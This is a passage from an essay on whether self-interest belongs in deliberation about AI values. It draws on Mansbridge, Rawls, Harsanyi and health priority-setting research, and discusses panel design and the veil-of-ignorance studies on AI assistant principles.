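The two sides differ more over how people should decide once they have heard one another. Archon Fung, who later became one of the nine co-authors, had proposed separating the forming of views from the making of decisions. As Mansbridge describes the proposal, people can explore and assert their interests while they form their views, but when they decide, they should choose the option with the best reasons behind it, even if another would suit them better. For example, someone might withdraw support from a proposal that favours them because other people are needier. Yet Fung also allows people to strike fair bargains when they decide, such as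 "you do for me this time, and I do for you the next". Mansbridge infers from this that self-interest cannot be confined to the earlier stage.

Mansbridge instead proposes an order of preference. People should vote for the common good if they can find one. If they can't, they should vote for the result of a fair bargain or negotiation. If there is none, they may vote for their own interests in a system that adds up everyone's interests fairly. Under this order, the 60 should vote against the rule if they agree that avoiding a net loss of 140 is the common good. If they don't agree, they might be allowed to pass it under the last step.

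Mansbridge partly guards against this by asking when majority rule is fair. People can reasonably accept it if they belong to different majorities on different questions, so that everybody wins sometimes. If the same 40 were going to lose every vote, they would have no reason to agree to the system in advance. A developer who trains one model on the majority's answers to hundreds of questions could leave the same minority losing on most of them.

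### "As much wealth as possible"

In their revised ideal, Mansbridge and colleagues accept self-interest as a reason only when people pursue it within limits set by rights, mutual respect, equality, reciprocity, fairness and mutual justification. They make an exception for questions of basic rights. They also ask participants to avoid coercive power as far as possible, though they recognise that no real discussion is free of it.

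An unqualified desire for as much wealth as possible conflicts with other people's rights, because theft would serve it as well as work would. It gives one person's gains full weight and everyone else's none, which is hard to reconcile with equality or respect. It also fails the test of reciprocity. If two people are dividing 100 units and each wants as much as possible, their claims add up to 200, and neither can accept the other making the same demand. The desire also can't be justified to anyone else, because nobody else has grounds to want this particular person to be rich.

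Now suppose the person wants as much wealth as they can have while being fair to everyone else. The wish is still self-interested, but both people can hold it at once. If they agreed that any share between 40 and 60 would be fair, each could openly argue for 60. Their interests would still conflict, but neither would be asking for something the other could rightly refuse to consider.

The same applies to the panel's fee. If a shop owner says "I want pictures as cheap as I can get them", the illustrator has no reason to agree. If the owner says "I want them as cheap as they can be while artists get a fair payment", the owner admits to wanting a low fee but accepts a limit on that interest, and the two can discuss what a fair payment would be.

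These limits also separate the revised ideal from plain bargaining. In *Concept Stretching*, Steiner (2008) thought political scientists were losing this distinction. Steiner criticized a mathematical model of a three-member jury by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen. Two jurors will convict only on at least three pieces of evidence, and the third needs only one. Each shares what they know when this helps to get the verdict they want, and otherwise they hide it or lie. They never change their minds about how much evidence is enough. Austen-Smith and Feddersen call this deliberation, but Steiner objects that it is strategic bargaining, because people who deliberate speak truthfully, consider the interests of others and can be moved by a better argument.

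Mansbridge and colleagues would not call the jurors' behaviour deliberation either, since they rule out deceit. Steiner goes further and would keep models of bargaining and deliberation apart because they rest on opposed views of human nature, even though real politics usually mixes the two. Researchers could then test which model predicts better in a given case. He expects bargaining to explain the price of oil and thinks deliberation may do better for world AIDS policy. His worry about mixing the two is reasonable for anyone reading a company's account of how it consulted the public. If "participants deliberated" could mean either that they persuaded one another or that they bargained to a compromise, the reader will not know which produced the rule.

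### What fairness leaves for interests to do

If self-interest counts only when it is fair, a critic could say that fairness provides all the justification. The shop owner's wish for cheap pictures would matter only because a fair rule has to take account of it, which is what Cohen and Rogers already said.

The objection is partly right, since fairness limits which claims people may make. But a rule can only be fair to people who have something at stake. If nobody wanted cheap pictures and nobody lost work to the assistant, the panel could not decide what to do from a commitment to fairness alone.

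Interests also have a role where fairness permits a range of results, as it does with the fee for each picture. The illustrator and the shop owner can settle on a figure only by comparing how much each dollar matters to them. Under a theory that admitted only reasons of fairness, they would have to stop talking at this point or toss a coin.

A greater difficulty is that people may disagree about what is fair, often in line with their interests. The illustrator may think fairness requires an artist's consent, while the shop owner thinks it requires that people who can't afford commissions can have pictures too. Both principles are respectable, and each suits the person who holds it. Mansbridge admits that when ideas of justice are in dispute and coincide with people's material interests, a sincere search for a common good that all accept may be impossible. The constraint of fairness therefore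 works less well when people disagree about what fairness means, which is when they most need it.

So the stronger claim survives, but in a form that Cohen and Rogers could accept with little change to their own view. The revised ideal differs much more from the views of Barber and of Ackerman and Fishkin, who would have people leave their interests unspoken. That difference matters more to someone designing a panel, because it determines whether the illustrator talks about lost commissions at all.

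### Whether permission hardens self-interest

Telling people they can argue for their own advantage might make them do it more. Fung warned his co-authors of this, and Mansbridge and colleagues concede that he may be right. Someone who has told a room "I need a fee of three dollars" may be embarrassed to accept two. Others who had been thinking about what was best for everyone may decide to look after themselves too. In the example of the 60 and the 40, the rule fails only if at least 11 people vote against something that would benefit them. If an invitation to talk about interests made even a few of them less willing to vote that way, the group could make a worse choice despite being better informed.

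The danger is probably greater for small stakes than for large ones. An illustrator who expects to lose their livelihood will be thinking about it whatever the organisers say, but a user who would save a few dollars a year might not think of that as an interest to defend until someone asks.

Afsahi (2021), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Deliberation*, is more hopeful about how self-interest affects a discussion. Afsahi sees a circular problem in the work of theorists such as Gutmann and Thompson, who expect participants to treat one another with respect and reciprocity but also expect people to learn these habits by deliberating. Inviting only people who already have the habits would exclude many others. Afsahi argues that self-interest can start the process, because people who want to be heard have a reason to listen to others. They explain themselves, wait their turn or offer a compromise,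 and others respond in kind. As this behaviour becomes normal, anyone who departs from it risks the group's disapproval. Afsahi calls the resource participants build up this way "deliberative capital".

The cycle can also run the other way, when a participant who wants to win the argument and thinks they can get away with it interrupts people or ignores what they say, and others start to do the same. Afsahi therefore recommends exercises that give people a selfish reason to behave well. In one, participants interview each other in twos or threes and then have to defend each other's positions in the next round. An illustrator who wants the shop owner to explain lost commissions well has a reason to explain the shop's costs well. In the other, participants write down after each round who behaved best, and someone reads out the names.

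The theory draws on Afsahi's experience of running discussions and on earlier research, but it doesn't directly address Fung's worry. Afsahi is mostly concerned with people's interest in how others treat them during a discussion, while Fung worries about what they want from the decision. A person could be courteous throughout and still hold out for three dollars. The mechanism may also depend on how long a group meets. Afsahi thinks people will struggle to take advantage of others in a small group with a limited number of rounds, because everyone can see what they do. But someone who knows it is the last round has less to gain from earning goodwill.

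Afsahi's list of signs of respect includes "using 'we' or 'our'". Mansbridge's couple avoided the subject by saying "we". A facilitator who praised them for this might have encouraged a pleasant conversation in which one partner gave up a career without either of them mentioning it.

### Taking people's wants as they find them

Critics on the left have a different complaint. *Is Deliberative Democracy (Still) a Critical Theory?* (2011), a conference paper from the University of Copenhagen, has the subtitle "Against Incorporating Self-Interest". A critical theory, in the tradition Habermas came from, tries to free people from beliefs that keep them subordinate. The title suggests that if participants may offer their existing wants as reasons, as the revised ideal allows, deliberation may do less to make them question where those wants came from.

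In *Emancipation or accommodation?* (2008), the political theorist Christian Rostbøll had already made a related argument about deliberative theory in general. He holds that theorists who merged Habermas's ideas with Rawls's lost sight of an important difference between the two on freedom. In his early work, Habermas was concerned with whether people's opinions are really their own. Rawls starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree and looks for terms on which they can live together. Rostbøll wants theorists to start instead from the fact that people often accept their circumstances without thinking about them.

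A freelance illustrator whose fees have fallen for years might, when asked what they need, say "a dollar a picture", because that is about what they have come to expect. The shop owner would gladly agree. The panel could then report a fair settlement that both sides accepted, but it would have written the illustrator's low expectations into the assistant.

Mansbridge has a reply, because the interests that deliberation should clarify are what people would prefer if they had all the relevant information, including information about the others involved, not whatever they say they want at the start. Mansbridge expects participants to question one another's claims about their interests, and argues that a ban on self-interest makes it harder for people to see through beliefs that others have taught them. For example, the workers who thought that the firm's good was their own had absorbed a mistaken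 idea of the common good, so a rule to think only of the common good would not have helped them.

Both arguments seem right, but about different procedures. A survey that only asks people what they want will also record their low expectations, so it would be open to Rostbøll's criticism. A discussion in which someone asks the illustrator "why only a dollar?" might correct those expectations. But nobody can observe what a person would want with full information, so an organiser who relied on that standard could easily substitute their own view. Mansbridge's tests for a considered view are whether the person formed it in free discussion, whether real alternatives were available, and what people who have changed their minds concluded.

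Mansbridge also suggests that people with similar interests, especially those with little power, should sometimes meet among themselves before they meet with everyone else. Illustrators who compared their accounts could find out that they had all been accepting the same low fees and that none of them thought the fees were fair. They might also talk one another into demanding a figure that nobody would later dare to lower, which is the hardening that Fung feared.

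## Whether a participant is a citizen, a judge or a representative

The couple with two job offers and the department with one post to fill had to live with whatever they decided. Mansbridge limits the defence of self-interest to cases like these, where people deliberate to reach "a decision binding on the participants". People who shape an AI's values mostly decide for others. A rater who never uses a chatbot may influence how it answers millions of users. Mansbridge and colleagues say that judges and administrators, who also decide for others, should recuse themselves from cases in which they have a personal interest. Representatives have a third role, in which they may press the interests of the people they represent. What the illustrator may say on the image panel depends on which of these roles the company has assigned.

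### A private deal between two panel members

Suppose the illustrator proposes to the shop owner that the assistant imitate, for free, every living artist except the illustrator. The shop owner gives up one style out of thousands, and the illustrator loses no commissions to direct imitation. Each can accept the other's reasons, and nobody has threatened anyone. If the rule affected only these two, the revised ideal would allow it. But it also affects thousands of other illustrators, who lose work and get nothing in return.

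Generosity can cause the same problem. An illustrator is free to accept one dollar a picture when the shop owner would have paid two, but if the rule setting that rate covers 50,000 illustrators, they also give up a dollar a picture for everyone else.

Citizens may press their own interests because everyone else bound by the decision can do the same. If all the members of an illustrators' cooperative met to decide how the cooperative's image model should behave, each could reasonably say "I need the money". The company's panel is different, because its rule binds millions of people who cannot answer the three members. A user who picks a formal tone for their own account doesn't owe anyone a justification, because the choice binds nobody else.

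A defender of the revised ideal could say that its fairness limits also protect outsiders, so the private deal violates those limits. That seems right, but it means that panel members can't just speak for themselves and trust the other side to do the same, because someone in the discussion has to look after outsiders.

### Raters who should pass a question on

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges. Developers give raters abstract principles, such as respecting privacy, which can be vague or conflict. When raters choose one reply over another, they in effect decide which principle takes priority.

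If raters are judges, they must not act on their own interests, even if they disclose them. A tax adviser who works part-time as a rater should recuse themselves from any question about whether a chatbot may help with tax returns. Recusal depends on having a stake, so it makes no difference whether the adviser wants to protect users or a business. This is an advantage when raters only tick a box, because their answers don't show their motives.

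Some raters have less discretion than a judge. Coyne quotes the researchers behind InstructGPT as saying that they were aligning it "to our preferences". When choosing raters, they counted it against an applicant to agree with them less than 75% of the time. A rater hired on these terms is more like a junior official who applies a superior's policy. Any effect of self-interest on the rater's answers is just a source of error, because the job is to predict what somebody else would say.

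Recusal is fairly easy to arrange for raters. A developer with thousands of comparisons can give the tax questions to someone else, provided it asks raters what other work they do. Recusal is much harder when nearly everyone has a stake, as in deciding how readily an assistant should do work that people are now paid to do. Courts occasionally face this problem too. In 1980 the US Supreme Court decided a case about federal judges' pay, including the justices' own, because any judge who replaced them would have had the same interest.

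If the members of the image panel with a stake in the outcome recused themselves, only the teacher would remain. A court loses little when it replaces a judge, because the parties still give evidence to the new one. The teacher would likewise need to call the illustrator as a witness.

### Speaking for other illustrators

Coyne denies that anyone gains authority over the public just by working as a rater. A group of raters might have some authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let its judgments count. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature" and thinks people can accept its power over them more easily than that of one randomly chosen person.

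Representatives can be as partisan as citizens about their group's interests, but they should give their own interests no special weight. For example, an illustrator who represents illustrators may ask for a higher fee, but may not make a private deal that sacrifices the group to protect one member.

Illustrators don't all want the same thing, though. A famous illustrator whose name users type every day would earn a lot from a fee for each picture. A beginner whose name nobody types would earn nothing from the fee and still have to compete with cheap pictures, and so might prefer a ban. If an illustrators' association had sent the panel member, it could consult both and replace a delegate who ignored the beginners, whereas a volunteer whom the company picked from a list is accountable to nobody.

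Choosing members by lot makes a panel resemble the population, but it can miss the people with the most at stake. Suppose one adult in 1,000 is an illustrator. The chance that a random panel of 100 adults includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,000 participants it is about 63%. Coyne separates representation from diversity for a related reason. Outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm someone, so a developer who wants to learn about harms needs a wide range of raters more than a proportional sample. The developer could reserve seats for illustrators, but it would then have to decide how many votes to give them.

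### Constitutional rules and ordinary policy

Mansbridge and colleagues permit self-interest in deliberation, but they allow it only as information when a decision concerns basic and generalizable interests, such as those that human rights protect. An interest is generalizable if everyone can share it, like the interest in not being tortured. Prisoners can tell a legislature what a harsh interrogation law would do to them, and the legislature needs to hear it. A contractor's interest in making money from the interrogations gives nobody a reason to pass the law. The prisoners and the contractor also should not settle the matter by bargaining.

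Gabriel discusses a similar division for AI, in which people might delegate the rules that help a system carry out low-level goals, but the "constitution" that fixes its fundamental goals and behaviour needs stronger endorsement. Because people reasonably disagree about which moral theory is true, Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that are "widely held to be fair". A bargain between whoever happened to be on a panel would not meet this standard, even if every member agreed to it.

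Human rights are Gabriel's main example of principles that people with different values might all accept, since people in many traditions endorse them for different reasons. Rights against harm have the widest support, but they rule out only some actions and leave most questions about an assistant's behaviour open. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. So the constitutional part of an AI's values may be quite small. It would include a rule against helping someone find a former partner who is hiding from them, but not a rule about how cheerful the assistant sounds.

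Coyne sorts questions differently, by whether they have a correct answer and who has the standing to settle them. Coyne would leave tone largely to the developer, use raters' knowledge to check medication doses, consult community standards on what is offensive, and give the public a binding say on whether a model should take sides in political controversies. The two ways of sorting don't always match. A medication dose has a correct answer and can also be a matter of life and death, but on either view a drug company's profits are no reason to recommend a higher dose.

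The fee for imitating an artist is an ordinary policy question, so the illustrator and the shop owner may each press for a figure that suits them. Consent is harder to classify. If living artists have a basic right to refuse imitation, the shop owner's savings don't count against it; otherwise, consent is also negotiable. Both sides can cite Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects authors' material interests in their work and everyone's right to enjoy the arts. The illustrator gains and the shop owner loses if the panel calls consent a right, which is a good reason to let people with no stake decide that question, even if the illustrator and the shop owner negotiate everything else.

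### Patients and the public

Health services have long faced this problem because they can't pay for every treatment, so a decision that helps some patients often leaves less for others. McCoy, Warsh and colleagues (2019), in *Patient and public involvement*, argue that organisers have confused patient involvement with public involvement, which has a different purpose. Organisers involve patients for their knowledge of what a condition is like. Researchers at University College Hospital in London, for example, asked men who had had prostate cancer how much they cared about side effects, the number of procedures and the length of a hospital stay. Organisers involve members of the public because they can be impartial when patients, doctors and companies want different things. Close experience of a condition therefore qualifies someone for patient involvement but counts against them for public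 involvement.

NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, recruited the 30 members of its Citizens Council to reflect the population of England and Wales. It excluded anyone who worked for the health service, private medicine, the health-care industry or a patient advocacy group. In Australia, a study of public funding for fertility treatment held separate sessions for women who had had the treatment and people with no experience of it.

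Citizen, judge and representative are roles rather than kinds of people, as *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* points out, since every patient is also a member of the public. Similarly, an illustrator could tell one panel about their lost commissions and serve as an impartial member of another panel on medical advice from chatbots.

The choice of whom to ask can change which treatments a health service favours, even if everyone answers honestly. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. Suppose people with a disability rate a year of their lives at 0.8, while members of the public who imagine having it say 0.6. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 QALYs by the patients' rating and 4 by the public's. A treatment that extends patients'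 lives by ten years without curing them is worth 8 QALYs by their own rating and 6 by the public's. In 1996 an American expert panel recommended using the public's ratings, partly because the public would be "blind to its own self-interest". *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* contrasts this with Swedish guidelines, which give preference to ratings from people who have the condition.

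Jansen, Helderman and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Processes for Priority Setting*, warn that consulting only people with a stake tends to capture private values and miss public ones, such as equal access and keeping costs down. If ten patient groups each ask for 15% of a budget, their requests come to 150%, and none of them has a reason to argue for restraint. Jansen and colleagues still want all affected groups to take part, but suggest that organisers could require them to also consider public criteria, such as cost-effectiveness and the severity of a disease. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* goes further, saying that when a decision should reflect the broad public interest, patients may supply information but should not be able to bias the result.

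The sociologist Peter Wehling disagrees. In *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* (2012), he draws on Mansbridge and colleagues to criticise panels that recruit "blank slates", people with no prior knowledge or views, because they are the least likely to challenge experts or to follow a question up once the panel ends. Associations of patients with rare diseases have achieved more by organising themselves, paying for research and openly pressing for their own needs. Wehling makes a good case that interested groups are effective, but that doesn't show that their influence is fair, since a drug company can be effective too. Rare-disease groups also helped to fill a gap in mainstream research, whereas on the image panel the shop owner would pay for any increase in the illustrator's fee.

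People without a special stake don't reliably defend public values either. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* describes a consultation in Israel where six groups of members of the public discussed health policy. Four groups would let people pay to choose their doctor in a publicly funded hospital, and five would keep charges for medical services. They accepted that this could disadvantage poorer patients but wanted the revenue. In the Netherlands, by contrast, *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* found that citizens, unlike patient representatives and professionals, gave some priority to the worse-off when surgery was scarce. *Self-interest, positional concerns and distributional considerations in healthcare preferences* found that both self-interest and concern about distribution mattered to respondents in the UK and the US.

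For the image assistant, it would make sense to divide the work. Illustrators and shop owners could first describe what imitation does to them. People outside both trades could then decide whether consent is a right and what range of fees would be fair. Finally, representatives of the two trades could negotiate within that range. This would use the illustrator's knowledge without letting the illustrator decide the whole question, but the company would have to run three meetings instead of one.

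### People with a stake and no seat

Some of the people a decision harms may not know it is being made. Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe argue in *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting* (2018) that health authorities have a special duty to find such people and give them good reasons to regard the process as fair. Their examples include patients who lose a treatment because a newly approved one has taken its funding. The image assistant could affect an illustrator in Lagos who has never used it in much the same way, because customers elsewhere can still type the illustrator's name into it.

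A company that recruits its panel from its own customers would miss people who are affected by its system but aren't customers. *Whom should we ask?* reviews a similar debate in health care, where some economists argue that taxpayers should decide how a service spends money because they pay for it. This argument works fairly well for a national health service, because the people who pay and the people who may need treatment are largely the same. But the subscribers to an image assistant can be quite different people from the illustrators who lose work to it.

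People in poorer countries have little say in AI ethics. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Inviting a few participants from these regions would help, but one illustrator from Lagos can't represent all of Africa.

Future people can't attend. They depend on the concern of people alive now, which Gabriel expects to weaken as the future people become more distant. Gabriel therefore thinks future people should count in their own right. A judge could have a duty to consider them, and a company could appoint someone to speak for them, but they could never correct a representative who got their interests wrong. Children are in a better position, because organisers can ask at least some of them. *Nothing about us, without us?* calls for involving children in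 the valuation of child health. Similarly, the company could ask teenagers who hope to become illustrators, and guess only the interests of people not yet born.

Allowing participants to argue for their own interests most benefits the people who are present. The company could partly correct for this by requiring the panel to discuss, before it votes, how each rule would affect non-users, people in other countries and later generations. The panel would then have to consider those effects, though it might still give them too little weight.

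### The company that asks the questions

A developer that consults the public usually chooses the question, the participants and how to combine their answers, then decides what to do with the result. The image company also has more money at stake than anyone on its panel, since it would lose customers under a ban, and a fee would raise its prices or cut its profits. The standard for judges would require it to recuse itself, but it can't do so completely because it has to train the assistant.

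*What health care services does the public want and who should decide?* argues that citizens, whom some would exclude from health decisions as self-serving, are no more likely to be biased than the physicians, hospitals and drug companies that already take part. Similarly, if the image company excluded the illustrator for having a stake but kept the final decision for itself, it would remove a small interest and leave a much larger one.

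A developer has legitimate interests. Coyne accepts that it owns the model and that its reputation depends on how the model talks to users, so Coyne would let it settle matters of style. When the developer makes a decision itself, it is also clear who should answer for any harm. A panel can obscure this if the company keeps control but advertises that the public decided. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which responsibility appears to move to someone else. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* similarly warns of "alignment-washing", where a process gives a false impression that a system meets ethical standards.

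Participants may not notice how much the organiser has already decided. Wehling reports that institution-sponsored panels often have little or no political effect, and that their members tend to adopt the dominant experts' framing of the issue. The image company could ask "How should the assistant credit the artists it imitates?" and get thoughtful answers from people who never discuss whether the assistant should imitate artists at all.

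Public bodies have not solved this problem either. Jansen and colleagues note in their 2016 article that public decision-makers join a discussion as one party among others and then make the final decision, and that it is still unclear how to do this fairly. But a health authority is usually accountable to an elected government, while a company is accountable mainly to its owners.

Following the 2018 checklist from Jansen and colleagues would at least make it harder to ignore a panel without anyone noticing. Under it, organisers should tell participants at the start how their input will be used, explain the decision to people who lose by it, and let them appeal. The image company could announce that the panel's decision on consent will be binding and its views on style only advisory. An outside body could choose the panel's members and write the question. Without a contract or a law, the company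 could still break its promise, or keep it for one version of the assistant and drop the rule from the next.

The company could also join the discussion openly as an interested party and say what a ban or a fee would cost it. The illustrator and the shop owner could then question its figures, which they have little chance to do if the company acts only as the host.

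## Hiding people's interests from them with a veil of ignorance

The image company could also ask its panel to choose a rule without knowing whom it would help. Each member would have to imagine that they might turn out to be the illustrator, the shop owner or someone who isn't in the room. John Rawls made this kind of choice famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance that hides the positions they will occupy in it. Researchers have since had people choose principles for an AI assistant in a similar way.

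### Self-interest without a position to defend

Rawls's veil of ignorance lets the choosers look after themselves rather than making them unselfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they are "motivated only by their own rational interests" and do not set out to benefit one another. Each wants a good share of what almost any life requires, such as rights, opportunities and income. Because they don't know which position they will end up in, they have a selfish reason to care what happens in all of them.

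The interests of people choosing behind the veil may be wider than narrow self-interest, because any of them could turn out to have a religion to practise or a cause to support. Rawls compares the choosers to trustees, who must do their best for the people they represent and can't sacrifice those people's interests out of kindness to people represented by someone else.

The veil hides from people their own class, race, sex, talents and even values, but leaves them general knowledge, such as how markets work. Rawls wanted to avoid a problem he saw in John Locke's social contract, where people know these things about themselves. The rich and powerful can then hold out for terms that suit them, and the rest may rationally agree to a constitution that gives the vote only to men with property.

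People can't bargain behind Rawls's veil because they don't know what they have to trade. They also have little to tell one another, since they all have the same information and motives. Under the revised ideal, the illustrator and the shop owner should explain their different situations, but they can't do this behind the veil because they don't know what their own situations are.

### One veil and two predictions

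Suppose four people must choose between two rules without knowing which position each will have. Rule M pays more in total, and rule P pays more to whoever gets least.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule M | 40 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Rule P | 25 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 20.5 |

If they knew their positions, the first two would want M, the fourth would want P, and the third wouldn't care. Rawls expected people behind the veil to use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. They would choose P, because its worst outcome is 15 and M's is 2.

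The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar device about fifteen years before Rawls, expected the opposite. He thought people should assume an equal chance of being in each position and choose whatever gives the best result on average. They would then choose M if the payoffs measure how well off people are, because an average of 23 is better than 20.5.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. If M gave the fourth person 14 instead of 2, its mean would rise to 26, but maximin would still pick P because its worst-off person gets one more unit. Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most choices. He defended it where people can't estimate the probabilities, where the guaranteed minimum is good enough that they care little about getting more, and where the alternatives could leave them with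 something intolerable. His case for P is therefore strong if 15 is enough to live on and 2 is not, but much weaker if the amounts are in pennies.

Harsanyi's method can also favour P, because it averages people's welfare, and an extra unit of money may matter less to someone who already has a lot. If welfare is the square root of the payoff, average welfare is 4.42 under M and 4.51 under P. So people who choose P in an experiment are not necessarily following Rawls.

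Both men thought that all rational people would agree with them. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how anyone could know this. Experiments can show what ordinary people do, but they can't settle what a perfectly rational person would choose.

### Trees for the worst-off

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies by a team from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The team recruited 2,508 people and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Each member had their own field, and the fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest from their own field.

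Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect trees "for the players who are most disadvantaged" or collect "as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields. The researchers randomly assigned some people to choose before they learned which field they had and others to choose afterwards.

The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. The odds are the probability that someone makes this choice divided by the probability that they don't. For example, if 40% of people who knew their fields made this choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63% made it behind the veil.

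| Study | Recruits | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task, described in words and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | 60-second video game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that their partners were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

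The true effect is probably closer to the figures from the two large studies than to the 9.3 in the first study. Even so, roughly doubling the odds is a substantial effect for such a simple change.

In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but no description of either principle, and the veil had no detectable effect on their choices. If people behind the veil were only protecting themselves against getting a sparse field, the charts should have been enough. Weidinger and colleagues think that people need principles in words to start reasoning morally about them. Another possibility is that the word "disadvantaged" appealed to people who didn't yet know how much they would lose by helping the disadvantaged. If so, a company could sway its panel through the names it gave the options. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

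The result of study 4 is odd if the veil works by making people think about others, since the only others in that study were bots. Participants who wanted to be sure of a decent bonus would have chosen the same way.

### Keeping a choice after the veil lifts

Rawls also expected people to stand by their choice once they learned their positions. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They looked closely at people whose first choice had helped them but would now work against them.

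Of the people in study 2 who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% kept that choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had made it knowing their field. People who had chosen to maximise the total were no more likely to keep that choice if they had made it behind the veil (29%) than if they had made it without the veil (33%). In the two small variations, studies 4 and 5, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

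The second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping the principle. Part of the gap between 66% and 30% could also appear even if the veil changed nobody's attitude. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 always favour the worst-off and the other 70 follow their own interests. If all 100 know they have sparse fields, they will all choose to help the worst-off, and 30% will keep that choice when they move to a dense field. Behind the veil, perhaps half of the 70 will choose to help the worst-off. Then 65 people make that choice and 30 of them (46%) keep it. The percentage would be higher only because the veil kept some self-interested people from choosing the principle.

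Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness explains people's choices behind the veil more than caution does. They asked participants why they had chosen their principle and recorded who mentioned fairness or equality. In study 1, mentioning either scored 51.2% on a measure of how well each factor predicted the choice, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political orientation. In study 4, fairness scored 29.8% and risk 8.9%.

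This comparison is biased towards fairness, because participants explained their choices after making them. Someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally mention fairness, whatever their reason was at the time. The risk questions were about general attitudes, not this decision. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." The participant could have cared about fairness, or could have chosen the fair option only because they had no advantage to pursue.

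### More than two principles

The harvesting game offered only two principles, and people may prefer something in between. A third rule might give the four positions 36, 28, 16 and 10, an average of 22.5. P would still be the choice under maximin, and M would still have the highest average. But someone who wanted the highest average that left nobody with less than 10 would choose the third rule.

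Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered people this kind of compromise in an earlier experiment, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes and reruns. Groups of five students discussed four principles for distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one, without knowing which income they would get. Of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed floor. Only one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls predicted, and only one chose to maximise the average with no floor. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) cites experiments by Bruner in which participants preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. So the majority who favoured the worst-off in the harvesting game may have done so partly because of the other options they were given.

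No one seems to have published a replication of the harvesting game with new human participants. Deck and colleagues replaced Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students with AI agents, and 29 of 33 groups chose the average with a floor. But the results depended on how the researchers set up the agents. With Chinese language models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest minimum, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A developer could use such agents as a panel because they have no trade or income to protect, but their decisions would still reflect choices made by the people who developed them.

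Participants in the harvesting game also decided alone and anonymously, without discussion, so nobody had to defend a choice to the person who would lose by it. The bonus was at most £1.50, which anyone can live without, so Rawls's reasons for maximin hardly applied. People may respond differently when a rule could end their careers.

### One death or five, and the last ventilator

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found that the veil moves people towards the greatest total benefit. They tested it on a philosophical puzzle, a medical dilemma, a real donation to one of two charities and the self-driving car dilemma.

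*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes these experiments. In the puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six and said what they would want if they cared only about themselves. They would have a five in six chance of living if the person was pushed, and a one in six chance otherwise. They then answered the ordinary moral question of whether it was acceptable to push, and were more likely to say yes than people who had not done the exercise.

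The exercise might have worked only because it made people calculate. To check this, the researchers had 735 people consider a car that could kill one passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the other a nine in ten chance, which took as much arithmetic but was not impartial. The first group was more willing to accept a car that sacrificed its passenger.

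These results are consistent with those from the harvesting game. In the trolley case someone dies either way, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin favors neither option. The options differ only in how many people die. In the harvesting game, helping the worst-off and getting the most trees required different choices.

The ventilator experiments are more useful for judging self-interest, because they compared people with different stakes. In the scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old has arrived just before a 25-year-old. Whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had a 50% chance of being each patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, participants would either die at 25 or live to 80, an average of 52.5 years. If the younger patient gets it, they would either die at 65 or live to 80, an average of 72.5.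 Rawls and Harsanyi would agree here on giving it to the younger patient, since that choice has both the higher average and the better worst outcome.

In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people after exclusions, all participants then said whether it was morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. Without the veil-of-ignorance exercise, 66% of people aged 18 to 30 said yes, compared with 33% of people aged 60 or over. After the exercise, 62% of each group said yes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil eliminated self-serving bias. However, the veil group included only 37 older people after the researchers excluded participants who failed a comprehension check. With everyone included, the share of older people who said yes rose from 33% to 55%.

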